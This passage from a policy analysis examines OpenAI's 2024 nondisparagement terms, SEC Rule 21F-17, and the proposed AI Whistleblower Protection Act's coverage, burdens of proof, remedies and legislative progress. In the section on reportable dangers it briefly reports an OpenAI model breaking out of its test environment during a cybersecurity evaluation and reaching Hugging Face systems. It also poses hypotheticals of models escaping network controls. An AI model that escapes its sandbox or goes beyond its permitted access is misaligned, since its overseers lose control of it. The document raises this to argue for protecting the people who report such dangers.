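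The letter relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that would impede such communication, even if the agreement silences no one. The rule is therefore the closest thing in the private sector to the ban that Grassley attached to spending laws. It applies to "any person", so it covered OpenAI even though the company was privately held.

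Kohn's firm described four alleged faults in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC. Read literally, they treated a report that OpenAI had misled investors as forbidden criticism.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for it would have revealed to OpenAI who was about to report it.
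- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements were the evidence of the violation.
- Employees had to waive compensation that Congress had created to encourage reports. They might still have gone to the SEC, but with less reason to take the risk.

The SEC had punished companies for similar terms before, starting in 2015 with the contractor KBR, which it sanctioned even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the people who had signed. Kohn's letter cited that case to argue that OpenAI's retreat in May should not end the matter. It asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, make the company inform past and current employees of their rights, fine it for each improper agreement and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy.

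The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint, though it may investigate without saying so. The SEC was enforcing the rule at the time. GAO counts 11 enforcement actions for impeding whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year, and a record penalty of $18 million in one case. Even a successful case would have had a limited effect, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations.

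An OpenAI spokesperson said in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (November 2024) that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that OpenAI had voided its nondisparagement terms in May. But the company distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibited.

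That distinction makes sense for disclosures to a rival company or a newspaper. It is much harder to apply to a regulator, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous may be test results or technical details that the company regards as trade secrets. An employee who can't share that evidence may have little to offer. AIWI also notes that the policy's protections against retaliation may not be legally binding. If so, they are soft rights in Devine's sense, since employees would depend on OpenAI to honour them.

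### How far Devine's principle applies to a private company

Devine does not appear to have commented on these events, but the principle he stated in 2014 fits the exit terms well in one respect. OpenAI decided what its former employees could say about its own conduct, just as Devine feared agencies would. Because OpenAI was threatening to take back something its employees had already earned, the terms are hard to defend as a private contract that employees are paid to sign and free to refuse.

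A federal employee can challenge a gag as a prior restraint because the First Amendment restrains the government, but an OpenAI employee generally cannot use that argument against OpenAI. Congress also could not copy the 1988 ban exactly, because that ban worked by controlling what agencies spend. Congress would have to regulate the contracts directly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do this by making waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable.

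Devine's rule that only Congress may restrict public disclosures would also go too far in a private company. Applied literally, it would let an employee publish a model's code unless Congress had specifically forbidden it. A narrower rule would let companies keep secrets from the public and competitors but never from the authorities. OSHA, the Labor Department's safety agency, already applies part of this rule. According to GAO, it will not close a retaliation complaint based on a settlement that stops the employee from reporting to the government. The agency offers a sample settlement that explicitly preserves the employee's right to report, much like the notice in federal secrecy agreements. But the signatories of the Right to Warn letter also wanted to be able to warn the public, and the narrower rule would not give them that right.

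## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Devine does not appear to have commented on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but his earlier work offers fairly clear criteria for judging it. In 2009 he wanted Congress to protect employees without gaps and give them normal access to court. His 2013 article, *The Whistleblower Protection Act Burdens of Proof: Ground Rules for Credible Free Speech Rights*, focuses on the burden of proof. The Government Accountability Project's checklist of international best practices adds protection from gag orders, a right to refuse illegal instructions, relief while a case is pending and personal accountability for managers who retaliate.

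Devine's organisation was named among the bill's endorsers when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes senators' press releases. In June it joined 21 other groups in a letter of support to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, as Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. These endorsements don't show which clauses Devine himself thinks are adequate.

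### Who could report

In the Senate text, section 2(6) of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. The bill would therefore protect the colleague working on training data, whom California's SB 53 probably leaves out, as well as a nurse at a hospital that merely uses an AI system.

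The 2025 text of the bill already covered contractors. Sayidali and two colleagues implied otherwise in August 2026, when they wrote that a later version improved on it "by extending protection to contractors". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which the same three wrote with a fourth colleague a month earlier, correctly lists contractors among the people covered.

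The bill leaves a gap in protection for people who work unpaid, including some of the outside researchers AI companies rely on to look for dangers in their models. A company that dislikes what these researchers find can cut off their access. Researchers employed by an independent evaluation organisation would have somewhat more protection. The bill would stop their employer from firing them for reporting an AI company to a regulator, but would probably not stop the AI company from ending its partnership with the organisation.

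Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They point to the early history of Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. This supports Devine's insistence on coverage without gaps. Their amendment would still leave out an independent researcher who tests a public chatbot without the company's agreement.

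### What they could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may create a substantial and specific danger to national security or public health or safety. The employee only has to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions.

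The danger clause would help the engineer who feared that a model could escape its test computers, because it applies even if no law forbids the test. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no threshold of casualties or damage. The engineer's fear is realistic. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

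A federal scientist can report a danger, but an AI employee would have to report a failure to respond "appropriately" to one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the response. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, that nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

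They overstate the burden a little, because the employee would need only good grounds for thinking the response inadequate. They don't raise a worse problem, which is that the bill, read literally, might protect the engineer's second warning but not the first. When the engineer first tells a manager about the flaw, the company has not yet failed to respond, because it did not know. A sympathetic judge would probably avoid that result, but Devine would have reason not to count on one, because he watched the Federal Circuit find exceptions in the word "any".

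The sponsors may have chosen the words deliberately. Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) described the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers", which suggests they were thinking of companies that ignore a known problem. Even so, deleting the phrase would do employers little harm, because "substantial and specific" already excludes vague fears.

### Whom they could tell

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and members of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem. This avoids a loophole that Devine fought, the 1995 ruling that removed protection from many employees who told a supervisor first. The bill does not explicitly rule out the 1998 exception for reports that employees make as part of their job.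 The ruling behind that exception interpreted a different statute, but AI companies employ people specifically to find dangers in models, and adding one sentence to the bill would remove any doubt about whether the exception applies to their reports.

Reports to the press get no protection. Nor do reports to watchdog groups, as Bullock and Arnold point out, which would include Devine's own organisation except when it acts as the employee's lawyer. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure in any of three situations:

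- the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the employee reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious;
- the employee reasonably believes that an official report would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. That is wrong for federal employees, since the air marshal Robert MacLean went to the press and won in the Supreme Court. The proposal fits Devine's idea of a "freedom to warn", but the last condition is very broad, since many employees who distrust their company could say that an official report would be futile. A narrower version could protect the warning but not the release of technical details.

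### From the Labor Department to a jury

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in a federal district court, where either side could have the case tried by a jury. Devine's organisation won this arrangement for other industries, but federal employees still lack it.

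Many companies require new employees to accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides any later dispute instead of a judge and jury. Critics call this forced arbitration because employees must agree before there is a dispute, often to get the job. Section 3(c) would stop a company from using such an agreement to block a claim under the bill. It would also make any other contractual waiver of the bill's rights unenforceable.

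Under the bill, an employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, a deadline that comes from the procedures of a 2000 law for aviation workers. The time limits for court actions are longer: six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee learned the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could miss the first deadline and never get to use the longer ones.

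### The burden of proof in a dismissal

The bill also borrows the aviation law's burdens of proof, which Congress had modelled on those in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Suppose the engineer tells a manager on 1 June that the company has ignored test results showing that a model can get past its network controls. On 15 June the company fires the engineer, citing missed deadlines. The engineer must show that each of the following is more likely than not:

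1. The report was a protected disclosure, which requires a reasonable belief and a recipient on the bill's list.
2. The people responsible for the dismissal knew about the report or suspected it.
3. The company took action against the engineer, which is obvious here.
4. The report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if the missed deadlines mattered more.

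The two-week gap is good evidence for the last point. The engineer does not need an email in which a manager admits the motive.

The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not", that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Written warnings from April about deadlines might meet that standard, especially if the company had fired other people with similar records. A critical performance review dated 8 June probably would not. Showing that the engineer really had missed deadlines would not be enough, because the company must prove that it would have fired the engineer, not just that it could have justified doing so.

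Devine cares so much about this rule because of his experience. Under the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1986 "could have" test, an agency needed only to find some other ground for the dismissal. Many victims of retaliation would lose if they had to prove exactly why the company acted, because the employer holds the personnel files and employs most of the witnesses.

Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example of how hard that can be. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, if her objections qualified for protection and she showed that they contributed to her firing, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation to the higher standard.

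But favourable burdens of proof are not enough for employees to win. Federal employees had them while they were losing almost every case at the Federal Circuit, and Sarbanes-Oxley provided them when OSHA rarely ruled for employees. Who decides the case seems to matter at least as much, which is a good argument for jury trials.

The bill is unclear about which burdens of proof apply in court. It expressly applies its own burdens to complaints "filed with the Secretary of Labor", but its rules for court actions cover only juries and deadlines. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies its burdens in both places. A company could argue that in court the employee must instead prove that they would have kept their job if they had said nothing. A judge might well reject this argument, since it would be odd for the rules to become harsher because the Labor Department was slow. Congress could resolve this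 by adding one sentence, but Gitau and colleagues do not include it in their amendments.

They do propose a presumption, copied from a California law, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This would add little in the engineer's case, where the timing is already suspicious. It would help someone fired ten weeks after reporting, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day.

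### Pay, equity and visas

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. These remedies are much better than those in SB 53, which does not expressly compensate people for lost pay. But the Act does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues report that courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as pay. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages.

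Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Suppose an engineer receives half in shares and is out of work for a year. If a court counted only salary, the doubled award would be about $557,000, equal to a normal year's pay. If it also counted the shares, the award would be about $1.1 million.

Neither calculation includes shares that the engineer earned in earlier years, which may be worth far more. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably already lets employees recover these shares, but an employee deciding whether to speak would want more certainty. They propose adding equity to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. Both changes seem worth making, since the first concerns what a court can award and the second what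 a company may do.

Money awarded years later may not help an employee on a work visa, who could have to leave the country after losing the job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues. They also want the authorities to be able to seek an order keeping any employee in their job during the case. The aviation law's procedures already allow the Labor Department to order reinstatement after a preliminary finding for the employee, but the record under Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that few employees would win such a finding.

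### Gags that nobody has enforced

The bill would stop a company from enforcing a contract against someone who makes a protected disclosure, but it would not penalise the company for writing the contract. OpenAI could still have offered its 2024 exit terms under the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo could have signed them and kept his right to report a danger to the government. If he had refused, OpenAI could have threatened his equity, because the bill forbids punishment for a protected disclosure or for helping an investigation and does not mention refusing to sign. The bill would not have given him any more freedom to criticise the company in public.

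Gitau and colleagues would therefore copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and forbid any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports. Under this bill, most employees with a gag clause in their contract would have suffered no retaliation to complain about, so an official would need to enforce the ban, as the SEC does with its own rule. Their proposed civil penalty could solve this if Congress applied it to the ban. It would let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Congress could also require AI companies to include a notice of whistleblower rights in their agreements, as it does for federal agencies. This would be cheaper and would reach employees before they decide to stay silent.

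### The case for a narrow bill

Bullock and Arnold defend the bill largely because it demands so little of companies. Companies must only refrain from punishing people for lawful reports, and don't have to test a model, delay a release or adopt a particular safety practice. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry, and they noted that even some commentators wary of AI regulation had reacted favourably to similar protections in California.

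Supporters of the bill take the worry about trade secrets seriously, but think the bill addresses it by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. An employer might still fear that test results sent to a member of Congress would leak.

Employees worry that the bill could leave them unprotected, because it covers only a "lawful act". Existing immunity for revealing trade secrets to an official covers only suspected violations of law, so if an engineer gave an official secret test results about a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the engineer had acted unlawfully. Extending the immunity to confidential reports of dangers would protect the engineer without letting anyone give secrets to a competitor.

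Employers could also object that part of the bill is broader than its title suggests. The bill defines an AI violation to include any breach of federal law "committed during" the use of AI. Read literally, this covers tax fraud in which someone used a chatbot to prepare the false accounts. As more office work involves AI, the bill could come close to the uniform private-sector law that Devine's organisation has long wanted. Congress should probably not pass such a law unintentionally, and courts might respond to this breadth by interpreting the whole definition narrowly.

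Without the bill, an employee's rights would depend on where they work. New York and Illinois already protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and California protects some, depending on the employee's job. These state laws are the best argument that a federal bill is unnecessary. The bill has no clause that overrides them, so employees could presumably use whichever law suited them better.

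The critics' proposed penalties would change the bill's politics more than their other amendments would. A manager who deliberately retaliates could face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. These penalties would provide personal accountability, which is on the Government Accountability Project's checklist, but they would also give companies a reason to fight a bill they have mostly not opposed. Congress could fix the definition of danger, the burdens in court and the treatment of equity without risking that opposition.

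### Progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the Senate bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Legisletter's bill tracker page, *S. 1792*, listed six cosponsors by June 2026, only one of whom sat on the 23-member committee responsible for the bill. It listed no action since the Senate sent the bill to that committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House companion, which went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

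In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, is another possible route to whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say, with some reservation, that it has the main features of Grassley's bill: a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a bar on forced arbitration. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appears to describe the same draft, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. If the three-year preemption, or overriding, of state laws covered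 whistleblower provisions such as those in SB 53, employees could lose them in exchange for the federal terms. A coalition of whistleblower groups had already written in December 2025 to support Grassley's bill and oppose federal preemption.

In July, House members introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

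Neither chamber appears to have voted on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act or the defence bill amendment by early December 2026. Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, *The Future of AI Regulation*, describes the Senate and House bills as still pending. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
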